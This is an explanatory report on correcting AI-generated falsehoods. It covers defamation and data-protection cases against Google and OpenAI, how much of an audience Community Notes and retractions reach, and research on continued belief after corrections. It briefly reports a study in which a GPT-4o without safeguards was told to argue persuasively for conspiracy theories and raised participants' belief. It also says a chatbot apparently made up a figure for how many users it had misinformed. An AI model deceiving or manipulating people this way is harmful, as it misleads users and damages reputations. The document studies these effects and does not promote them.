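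Lambert cautions that this is one trial court's ruling on unusual facts. It doesn't settle what happens if readers believe the answer, the company has received a complaint, or the victim can document a financial loss. Wolf River says all three apply to its case. It also doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it would normally only have to prove negligence.

So far that case has mostly been about which court should hear it. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to a federal court in June. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Ten months after Wolf River sued, no court had considered whether Google was liable.

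Keene and Starbuck have got further. A federal judge let part of Keene's case proceed in September 2026, and in July Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's. Neither ruling decides whether Google defamed anyone. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case, that an AI answer can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the parties told the court Keene's trial should take about a week. Almost a year later, in October 2026, Keene was still revising his complaint.

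Settlements can be faster. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August, and Meta hired him as an adviser on its AI.

### An injunction in Munich

The German publishers got a court order much sooner because they asked for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before a full trial. They found the false Overview on 20 January 2026 and sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

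The court ruled on 28 May, 115 days after the letter. It ordered Google not to repeat specific claims about the publishers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order doesn't require Google to tell anyone who saw the earlier summaries that they were false.

Google argued that it was acting as a search engine and passing on information from other websites. On that view, it would be liable only if it failed to act after someone alerted it to an obvious violation, and it said the publishers' complaints hadn't shown one. It also pointed to negative customer reviews of the publishers and argued that there was no danger of repetition because the disputed text was gone.

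The judges held Google directly liable because they regarded the Overview as Google's own content. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this legal theory more unusual than the error. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges also noted that Google could have compared the summary with its sources without contacting anyone. This is a strong point, because a search engine can check its summary against a stranger's web page more easily than it can investigate whether the page is true.

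Google said it would appeal the German ruling, according to Foo's (2026) Reuters report, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, so the ruling may not last. As a regional court's decision, it also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

### The right to rectification

Individuals can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay. Companies normally have one month to answer a request and can extend this by two more. The person doesn't have to prove malice or financial loss. But the law protects only individuals, so the Munich court couldn't apply it to the publishers.

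The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested this right against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date in its model. It could block answers about the person, but that would also have blocked accurate information.

The group's second complaint, made to Norway's authority in March 2025, was that ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included correct details about his family and home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

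The two complaints raise the question of what counts as rectifying a model. If the aim is to stop readers from being misled about Holmen, accurate answers may be enough, provided that they stay accurate when the search fails or someone words the question differently. If the law requires OpenAI to correct the model itself, engineers may not be able to make or verify the correction reliably. The one-month deadline does little to settle this, because it applies to the company's reply and not to a regulator's decision on whether that reply was good enough.

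### The case against liability

Google describes the Munich errors as "specific and narrow" and says the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate. That is relevant to whether the product is useful, but it doesn't address the complaint of a person falsely called a criminal. Companies also point to their warnings that AI makes mistakes. This defence worked in Walters's case, where the only known reader was sceptical. It is less convincing for Wolf River, whose customers acted on the summary. According to PPC Land, Google's warning there was visible only to people who clicked "Show more", and it described the AI as experimental without indicating that the claims might be false.

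A better objection is that liability could make AI systems less informative. No company can anticipate every false sentence its model might write about someone. If each one could lead to a lawsuit, the safest response would be to block names, and users would lose accurate information, as they did with Brian Hood. The Munich order creates some of this pressure, because Google faces a fine if the system repeats one of the listed claims. Making companies liable only after a specific complaint would reduce the problem, since they would know which claims to test for. This would work only if they accepted complaints promptly and tested more than one wording of the search.

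It is also hard to prove who saw the false answer. Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the statements he was suing over. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that this figure was unreliable, since Starbuck's own case was that the AI routinely made things up. Google is right to doubt the figure, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, so it probably made the number up. But Google is much better placed than Starbuck to find the real number. Adams let the case continue, partly because Starbuck also described two people who had asked him about such claims.

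Few of these cases may reach a verdict. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle when they look vulnerable, because losing could encourage many more lawsuits. A settlement may compensate the victim, but if its terms are private, people who believed the false answer may never learn that it was wrong.

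## How much of the audience does a correction reach?

Researchers can estimate how many people saw a false post or article before it was corrected, because people view it in one place over hours or years. A chatbot, by contrast, gives each false answer to one person.

Suppose the attention a post receives halves every *h* hours. After *t* hours, a share of 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its views is still to come, so the share that comes before a correction at *L* hours is:

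share of views before the correction = 1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)

With an illustrative *h* of 6 hours, 21 percent of the views come before a correction at 2 hours, and 87 percent come before one at 17.6 hours. The 17.6 hours is Wu and colleagues' approximate sum of two medians for health posts on X.

### How fast attention fades

The half-life of an ordinary post seems to be much shorter than six hours. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the views of about 5,000 tweets for 11 hours in January 2023 and counted them again after 24 hours. The median tweet got half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes because a few tweets took much longer.

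These were random tweets, and most had tiny audiences. In a similar sample from the same study, the median tweet had seven views after half an hour. Posts that attract fact-checks are far more popular and probably keep drawing views for longer. Some tweets also draw views for longer than the formula predicts. With a half-life of 80 minutes, a tweet should get almost no new views after a day, yet about a third of the tweets gained more than 10 percent in views between the first day and the third.

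A rumour lasts longer than any single post because people keep posting new versions of it. In the election rumours that Wack and colleagues studied, 79 percent of the posts were shared by day four, which gives a half-life of about 43 hours when fitted to the formula. The figure is rough because it is based on posts instead of views and doesn't account for the early period when a rumour is still growing.

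The table shows the share of views that come before the correction with each of these half-lives.

| Correction lag | Half-life of 80 minutes (median tweet) | Half-life of 6 hours (illustration) | Half-life of 43 hours (election rumour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 65% | 21% | 3% |
| 17.6 hours | Over 99% | 87% | 25% |
| 4 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 79% |

So a note that arrives the next morning is nearly useless for most individual posts but can still come early in a rumour's spread. Fact-checks are often too slow even for rumours. In Wack and colleagues' data, the typical fact-check came three days after the rumour peaked, and 32 percent took more than a week.

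If some corrections are fast, putting the average lag into the formula overstates the share of views that come before a correction. For example, if half of all notes took 2 hours and the other half took 33.2, the average would be 17.6 hours. With a six-hour half-life, the formula gives 87 percent of views before the note for that average, but the actual share would be 59 percent if the posts were equally popular. Speeding up some notes a lot may therefore help more than speeding up all of them a little.

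### Do notes slow a post's spread?

A note can also reduce a post's later views if it discourages people from sharing the post. In X's own tests during the pilot phase, users who saw a note were less likely to repost or like the post. The first large study of notes' effect in practice had less encouraging results.

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, studied 30,267 English-language tweets that had received proposed notes. X began showing notes to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to users worldwide on 11 December 2022. To test whether notes reduce sharing, the researchers checked whether reposts of misleading tweets with a displayed note fell after those dates, compared with reposts of misleading tweets whose notes never qualified for display.

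After the American launch they did fall, by 35.5 percent. But tweets that note writers had judged accurate fell by a similar 39.5 percent against the same comparison group, even though X doesn't display notes on such tweets, so something other than the notes probably caused the fall. Chuai, Tian and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the noted tweets directly with the accurate ones. They also compared tweets whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for display, and again found no significant fall.

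They attributed this to how slowly notes appeared, an average of 2.85 days after the tweet in the American phase and 2.23 days in the worldwide phase. The fastest note in the dataset took 80.2 minutes, slightly longer than the median half-life of a tweet.

Other researchers have since measured engagement with individual posts before and after a note appears. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They report that displaying a note substantially reduces later reposts and other engagement, and makes authors more likely to delete the post, which also removes the note. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) cites a May 2026 Nature Communications study of 237,180 noted posts and their reposts, which also found that notes broadly reduce spread once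 they appear but often come after the most viral stage.

Both sets of findings can be right, because the newer studies measured what happens after a note, while Chuai, Tian and colleagues measured totals over a post's whole life. If a note appears after a delay *L* and cuts later sharing by a fraction *r*, and sharing has a half-life *h*, the total falls by only *r* × 2^(−*L*/*h*). For example, if a note halves later sharing and the half-life is six hours, a note after 2 hours reduces total sharing by 40 percent, while one after 17.6 hours reduces it by less than 7 percent.

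The earlier study could easily have missed an effect that small. Based on the published coefficient and standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval for its comparison of noted and accurate tweets after the American launch runs from about 41 percent fewer reposts to 17 percent more. Chuai, Tian and colleagues also looked separately at the fastest quarter of notes and found no significant effect. But some of those notes took nearly 14 hours to appear, and on the same assumptions a note that late would reduce the total by about 10 percent. The study is good evidence that notes in 2022 and 2023 did not greatly reduce the overall spread of misleading tweets, but it is not good evidence that a note has no effect on the people who see it.

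### Do the same people see both?

A note beneath a post reaches future viewers without any effort on their part. People who have already seen the post have to return to it, find the correction elsewhere or hear about it from someone. Reaching either group with a separate fact-check article is harder, because they have to come across it independently of the post.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of reach is a study by Guess and colleagues, cited by Wack and colleagues, of visits to unreliable websites during the 2016 US election. It found that fewer than 3 percent of the people exposed to an article containing misinformation also read the matching fact-check. The study predates Community Notes and AI chatbots, so it shows how few of these people separate fact-check articles reached at the time, but not how corrections perform now.

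Wack and colleagues similarly found few links to fact-checks in their own data from 2022. They counted 12,510 posts linking to a fact-check and 1,045,373 other posts about the same rumours, so about 1.2 percent of the posts linked to one. Among users who took part in the conversation, 4.15 percent of those on the left shared a fact-check, compared with 0.30 percent of those on the right and 0.38 percent of the rest.

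The people sharing the fact-checks were also mostly not the people sharing the rumours. Right-leaning users wrote 74 percent of the posts about right-leaning rumours but only 10 percent of the posts fact-checking them, while left-leaning users wrote 80 percent of the fact-checking posts. The gap was much smaller for left-leaning rumours, where left-leaning users wrote 97 percent of the posts and 85 percent of the fact-checks.

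These figures measure sharing, but many people read posts they never share. A single fact-check from a popular account could reach more people than hundreds of obscure posts. Wack and colleagues also counted only links to formal fact-checks, so they put replies that explained the error in plain words in the other group. Replies crossed party lines more often, and 43 percent of those that linked to a fact-check went from a left-leaning user to a right-leaning one. Such a reply appears under the original post, where at least some of the people who saw the false claim may see it.

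Community Notes avoids part of this problem by attaching the correction to the post. However, Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that notes may still fail to reach politically diverse users, because people on social media tend to see posts from their own side.

### Telling people who have already seen it

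Since 2023, X has notified people who engaged with a post before a note appeared on it, according to Social Media Today. Engadget reports that X notifies anyone who liked, reposted or replied to the post once raters have found the note helpful and it has been visible for 24 hours. X notifies the post's author after six hours.

In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would also send these people a direct message, which is harder to overlook than a notification. By early August the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 had reported that X had launched the messages, sent from the account @NoteUpdates. Meta similarly alerts people on Facebook, Instagram and Threads who liked, shared or commented on a post that later receives a note. But Innovation Village reported that Meta had published only about 6 percent of the more than 15,000 notes its contributors had submitted.

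Neither system alerts people who only looked at the post, and they are usually the great majority. Imagine that 100,000 people see a fake video and that 87,000 of them see it before the note. If 3 percent of these early viewers liked, shared or replied to it, and a third of those opened the alert, the alert would reach 870 people. The other 13,000 would see the note beside the video. The correction's reach would be about 14 percent, nearly all of it from future viewers. (The 3 percent and the one-third are made up, and neither company appears to have published real figures.)

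The alerts may still be more useful than the numbers indicate, because people who shared the video are best placed to correct it among their own followers. The 24-hour wait is harder to justify. It protects users from alerts about notes that X later withdraws, but the alert then arrives after most of the resharing is over.

Platforms can also limit how many people need correcting by demoting false posts. Augenstein and colleagues note that Meta used to stop its systems from promoting posts that independent fact-checkers had labelled false, but in 2025 it did not do this for posts with notes. If demotion cut the later audience in the example from 13,000 to 3,000, the correction would reach about 4 percent of the audience instead of about 14, even though 10,000 fewer people would have seen the falsehood. Reach is therefore a poor measure of success unless the size of the audience is also known.

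Few experiments have tested contacting people after they have seen a falsehood. Chuai, Renault and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment on X in which researchers directly corrected users who had shared false political news. Those users then reposted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic material, although the posts they wrote themselves didn't change. A public correction from a stranger is likely to feel more hostile than a private notice from the platform, so the experiment may be a poor guide to the effects of X's alerts.

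*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested advertisements that encouraged people to follow reliable sources of health information. The researchers identified X accounts that had spread several health falsehoods to large followings, then targeted those followers through X's advertising system, using lists of 20,000 users each. The advertisements didn't change whom people followed, but they weren't corrections of a particular claim, so the result doesn't show that such corrections would fail. The study also shows that outsiders can reach the audience of a known source of falsehoods using only the platform's normal advertising service.

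### Reach for AI errors

Nobody appears to have measured the reach of a correction to an AI-generated falsehood. Estimates based on the formula and on evidence about other falsehoods differ widely between routes.

Among AI-generated falsehoods, fake images and videos on X are the most similar to the cases researchers have studied. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated videos received their first proposed Community Note after a median of 11.3 hours. If a video's views have a half-life of six hours, 73 percent of them would come before anyone had written the note, and deciding whether to show it takes hours more.

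News articles probably hold attention for longer than posts, but their corrections are often slower. The New York Times took 17 days to replace its invented Poilievre quotation. If an article's readership halved every two days, 99.7 percent of it would come before a correction that late. An editor's note reaches only new readers. A newspaper could email subscribers who had opened the article while logged in, but none of the publishers in the cases described earlier is known to have done so. Corrections to official and corporate reports also reach only new readers, and the publisher often doesn't know who downloaded the first version.

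Scientific papers are the exception, because people keep using them for years. Pfeffer and colleagues cite older library research that found half-lives of 3 to 12 years for scientific literature. At those rates, only 4 to 16 percent of a paper's use would come before a retraction at 280 days, which is how long it took to retract the PNAS commentary with invented references. Online reading is probably more concentrated in the first weeks, but a journal that takes nine months can still warn most of a paper's eventual users.

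Many of these users never get the warning, or ignore it. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, a study of biomedical research, 94.6 percent of the citations made after a retraction didn't mention it. This is an imperfect measure of reach, because some citing authors may have read the paper before its retraction, and others may have known about the retraction and not said so. A reader's chance of noticing a retraction also depends on the database. In earlier work that the study reviews, PubMed labelled all 150 retracted papers, while EBSCO CINAHL, which covers nursing, labelled none of those checked there.

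Publicity helps a correction reach more people, but slowly. The Lancet partially retracted Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38 percent of the works citing it between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction. By 2018, 54 of 61 citing works mentioned one of the two retractions. An obscure paper with two invented references will get far less attention.

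Corrections to chatbot answers have the lowest reach. A repair changes only future answers, so even an instant one reaches nobody who has already seen the falsehood, although it may protect many other people. Companies could reach some of those who saw it, because chatbots with user accounts normally store past conversations. A provider that had confirmed a false claim about a named person could search for it and place a notice in the affected chats. This would mean searching private conversations, and the search could easily miss differently worded versions. Notifying people who saw a false search summary without logging in would be harder still.

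### Do corrected authors post fewer falsehoods?

A correction could reduce future errors if it made the author more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues tested this with 19,854 X accounts and 11.9 million original posts. They compared what authors posted in the four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. As controls, they used similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and assigned each a matching hypothetical correction time.

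Authors didn't change how much they posted after a first correction (estimated difference −0.1 percent, 95 percent range −2.7 to +2.6 percent). The number of misleading posts, as classified by a GPT model over the four days before and after, rose by an estimated 3.8 percent (95 percent range −0.7 to +8.4 percent). This result makes a meaningful improvement in those first few days unlikely.

Users who had posted the most misleading material beforehand may have posted more of it afterwards. Over the next four weeks, the top quarter published 10.2 percent more posts and an estimated 8.3 percent more misleading ones. The increase in misleading posts was no longer statistically significant once Chuai, Renault and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. The proportion of misleading posts didn't detectably change, so these users seem to have posted more in general, whether misleading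 or not.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it couldn't include accounts that had been suspended or deleted before the data was collected. It also can't show whether account holders read the notes, though many had more than one chance to learn from them. About 36 percent of the corrected accounts had received notes on more than one post, and these accounts received 76 percent of all corrections. Each new falsehood from such an account needs its own note, and most of the people who see the falsehood may do so before the note appears.

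There was one sign that corrections affect an author's audience. In an exploratory analysis, corrected authors' later posts received fewer reposts and replies each during the first week after the correction.

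## Does a late correction still change what people believe?

Corrections usually change what people believe, often by a lot at first. But people who accept a correction may still draw conclusions from the falsehood, which psychologists call continued influence. Much of the correction's benefit can also fade within weeks. There is less evidence about the effect of delay, because few experiments have tested corrections given more than two days after the claim.

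### The warehouse fire

In the classic experiment, by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read short messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. An early message implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later one withdraws this. In the usual version, other participants read the story without the withdrawal, or without any mention of the materials. Everyone then answers some questions that test memory of the report and others that require inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

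*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that corrections in these experiments typically make people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never heard of it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes in its review of the research that this happens even among people who demonstrably remember the correction.

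Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. The model-updating account is that readers build a picture of an event, such as a fire caused by flammable materials. If a correction takes away that cause without supplying another, readers keep the old one rather than accept a fire with no cause. The retrieval-failure account is that readers store both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. Both accounts could be right. The first suggests that a correction should offer another explanation, and the second suggests that people need reminders of the correction.

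In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 participants read a news report that blamed a company's chemical waste for the closure of a waterworks, then withdrew the accusation. The accusation and the withdrawal each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and participants learned the source either just before reading the statement or only afterwards.

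The source's credibility affected how much participants kept believing the accusation, but only if they knew the source in advance rather than learning it afterwards. The effect came mostly from changes in how they understood the event. Retrieval failure alone can't easily explain this, because everyone knew the sources by the time they made their final judgements. The result favours the model-updating account, although Hey and colleagues also found some effects that this account couldn't explain by itself.

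### Average effects and the backfire claim

A falsehood still influences people after it is corrected, but the remaining effect is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of *r* = −0.05, where zero would mean the correction had removed the falsehood's influence entirely. Corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source or people had encountered it several times. They worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood.

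The form of the correction matters too. For *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment disputing a false claim. The comments lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and adding a link to a fact-check did not clearly help. In Britain few people believed the posts to begin with, so there was little belief to reduce. On X, critical replies usually appear long before a Community Note, so the fastest corrections may also be among the weakest.

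Corrections rarely strengthened the false belief in later studies, although some researchers had feared they could backfire. People might defend a belief tied to their identity, or a correction might make a falsehood more familiar by repeating it. Familiarity is a concern because repetition makes even known falsehoods seem truer. Still, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, calls backfire effects "fairly rare".

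Seeing a claim and its correction together may help people notice the conflict and revise their beliefs. Research reviewed in *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) suggests that restating a myth when retracting it works best. An editor's note that identifies an invented quotation is therefore probably more useful than one that only mentions a change to the article.

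### Seconds, days and weeks

Brashier and colleagues' experiments can seem to show that late corrections work best. They had 2,683 participants rate the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Depending on their group, participants saw a "true" or "false" label before, alongside or after each headline, and a control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without labels.

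Labels shown after a headline reduced errors in the second round by 25.3 percent compared with the control group, while labels shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6 percent. Labels shown before the headline increased errors by 6.6 percent in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7 percent in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a label is easier to remember when people have already made a judgement, because it then works as feedback.

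This doesn't show that a delay of days is harmless, because the labels appeared immediately after participants had read and rated each headline. The week's gap came between the label and the final test. People scrolling through a feed may not form the initial judgement that made the feedback useful. The advantage of showing labels afterwards came mainly from true headlines. For false headlines, labels shown afterwards and labels shown alongside did not differ significantly in effect.

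*Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) found no evidence that it mattered whether participants read a correction minutes after the mistaken report or two days later. A later experiment by Miller and colleagues also found no significant difference between corrections given after ten minutes and after two days.

Corrections may work somewhat less well after a longer delay. Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, compared an immediate correction with delays of a day and a week. When the correction offered another explanation, participants who waited a week relied more on the false information in their reasoning than those who waited a day or not at all. When the correction came from an authority instead, the week group relied on the false information more than the day group, but not significantly more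 than the immediate group. Only 86 students took part, split among three groups, so these differences are uncertain. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well after a time lag, but other differences between the studies they combined could have contributed.

A correction within two days therefore seems to keep most of its effect on the people who see it, and most displayed Community Notes probably appear within that time. The corrections at the New York Times and KPMG came much later than any in these experiments. Even a correction that fully restores accurate beliefs can't undo what people did in the meantime, such as cancelling a contract.

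### How long the effect lasts

In Rich and Zaragoza's experiments, belief in the mistaken information rose again during the two days after the correction, although participants still remembered the correction. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) found similar fading in two larger experiments with 6,983 participants, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*. The effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks.

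Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts* reports that the effect of fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days. The first experiment used real claims about American politicians, and the second used misleading claims about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and Kamala Harris's position on police funding. Some participants in the second experiment received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, and they were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. The reminders did not repeat the full fact-check, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect a repeated correction would restore.

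Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) explains that such a simple reminder works because people may still remember the correction but no longer have it in mind when they judge a claim. This would also explain Rich and Zaragoza's result, since someone can remember a correction when asked about it and still not think of it at other times. This retrieval-failure account fits Hey and colleagues' experiment less well.

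Other evidence suggests that the benefit sometimes lasts longer. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments during the 2020 American election and found that gains in accuracy shrank but lasted beyond the first measurement. However, fact-checks had almost no effect on attitudes, so a voter may accept that a claim about a candidate is false without liking the candidate any better.

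Falsehoods lose influence over time, as corrections do. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, both had much smaller effects after a delay than immediately. Fading corrections are therefore most worrying when people see the falsehood again after forgetting the correction, which is likely when copies of an AI error stay online uncorrected.

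### When AI wrote the falsehood

People seem to judge AI-written falsehoods in much the same way as human-written ones. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, asked people in 27 European countries to rate headlines about the war in Ukraine. Participants rated false headlines as less accurate than true ones, and their ratings differed little between human-written and AI-written headlines. Longer text, or a chatbot that responds to a reader's doubts, could be more persuasive than a headline.

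Naming AI as the source doesn't protect readers much either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-sided article that ChatGPT drafted in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article influenced readers' reasoning about as much under the byline "ChatGPT" as under a human name. ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes, placed after the article, had no significant effect.

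A longer warning before the article, explaining why AI output can be biased or false, lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims worked better, but only the correction and the warning together removed the influence entirely. A correction that blames "an AI tool" would therefore probably do little unless it also explained what was false. Hey and colleagues' finding about sources revealed too late supports this, although their sources were people.

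A detailed correction can more than reverse the effect of a falsehood, at least at first. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o without safeguards to argue for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the AI had misled them, and a chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

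The conditions strongly favored this correction, which reached every participant straight after the falsehood and addressed the particular claims each person had read. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that people can abandon beliefs they have just acquired from an AI, but not that they would do so after a brief editor's note two months later.

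Checking while reading may prevent some false beliefs from forming. In a 560-person experiment reported in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who had web search results alongside a chatbot's hallucinations rated the hallucinations as less accurate than participants without search results did.

### When AI writes the correction

People already ask chatbots to check posts, so the effect of a chatbot's errors matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans how much they trusted political headlines before and after discussing each one with a chatbot that could search the web. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 and had either a left-leaning or right-leaning persona. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale.

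| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, but it still made people more likely to believe the headline. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80 to 91 percent of headlines, depending on the study, the persona and whether the headline was true, so they helped more often than they misled. They were told to use fact-checking sites where possible, and a general chatbot without such instructions might be wrong more often.

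An older experiment shows that inaccurate fact-checks can mislead people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested ChatGPT 3.5, which, according to He and colleagues, labelled only 15 percent of true headlines as true. Its checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and they lowered belief in true headlines that it wrongly called false. Newer models make this mistake less often, but Grok made it about the genuine photograph of a starving girl in Gaza.

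A chatbot that gives correct answers may not make its users better at judging claims themselves. As its title indicates, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that the conversations reduced people's belief in the false claims they discussed but did not give them a lasting ability to spot falsehoods.

### What a retraction costs the publisher

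A publisher is often in the best position to correct its own error, but doing so can reduce trust in it. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed with a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State. Among people who saw no correction, 63.3 percent considered the claim at least somewhat accurate. The share was 53.2 percent when someone else questioned the story and 19.0 percent when CBC retracted it.

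The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.86 points on a four-point scale and reduced trust in CBC by 0.11. The outside criticism reduced trust by 0.06, so CBC would have lost some trust even without a retraction. The retraction was more effective than the criticism partly because of how each was worded. CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only questioned the source. A critic with clear proof might have done better.

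This error did not involve AI, and admitting AI use could damage trust more. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that readers reacted more strongly to learning that a newsroom had used AI than to explanations meant to reassure them. That research was about disclosure, not errors, but it may help explain why some publishers have corrected AI mistakes without mentioning AI.

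### Invented quotations and references

An invented quotation can leave an impression of a person as well as a false belief about what they said. The closest evidence comes from deepfakes, synthetic videos of people saying or doing things they never did. In two experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants watched a fake video in which a witness accused someone. A specific warning that the video was fake only partly reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the damage faded within a week anyway.

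Written claims about people may be easier to correct. *Did he or didn't he?* describes the evidence as mixed on whether retracted claims still affect impressions of a person, and suggests that they may do so only when they fit with other things people have learned about that person. If so, plausible invented quotations would affect readers the longest, and these are also the hardest for editors to catch. Replacing the quotation with a real one, as the New York Times did, avoids leaving a gap in the story, but nobody appears to have tested whether this works for AI errors.

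The warehouse fire experiment is probably the most relevant to invented references. Participants kept attributing the fire to a cause that the report had withdrawn. Similarly, a reader who has accepted a claim in a paper may keep believing it after learning that the cited work doesn't exist. A useful correction would therefore delete the reference and state whether other evidence supports the claim.

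The rates of fading are less likely to carry over. Chae and colleagues measured them on claims about politicians, which people may hear again from news reports and campaigns. The evidence on short user comments comes only from COVID-19 posts. An obscure reference isn't repeated this way, but it can last without anyone remembering or believing it, because a researcher who saved it to a reference list before the correction can paste it into a new paper years later.

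## Do chatbots change their answers after a correction is published?

Chatbots often change their answers after a correction, sometimes within a day, but they don't do so reliably. A published correction can affect an answer in two ways. A chatbot that uses retrieval may find the correction when it searches the web. Otherwise, the correction has to be in the text that developers use to train a later model. (Companies can also repair particular answers by hand, as Google and OpenAI have done after complaints.)

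Retrieval is faster. On X, Grok picked up the note on the fake airport video within about a minute, but the open web involves more steps. A search engine has to index the correction, the chatbot has to run a search that matches it, the page has to rank high enough for the chatbot to open it, and the model has to read it correctly. If a chatbot searches for 90 percent of questions, opens the correction in 80 percent of those searches, and reads it correctly 95 percent of the time, the correction would improve only about 68 percent of its answers.

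Corrections take longer to reach a chatbot through training because every model has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing published is in its training data. A fact-check from June can't be in the training data of a model with a March cutoff, no matter how long that model stays in use. It may enter the next model's training data if the developer collects the page and doesn't filter it out. A model that has learned a correction from training can apply it without searching.

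### Asking before and after a fact-check

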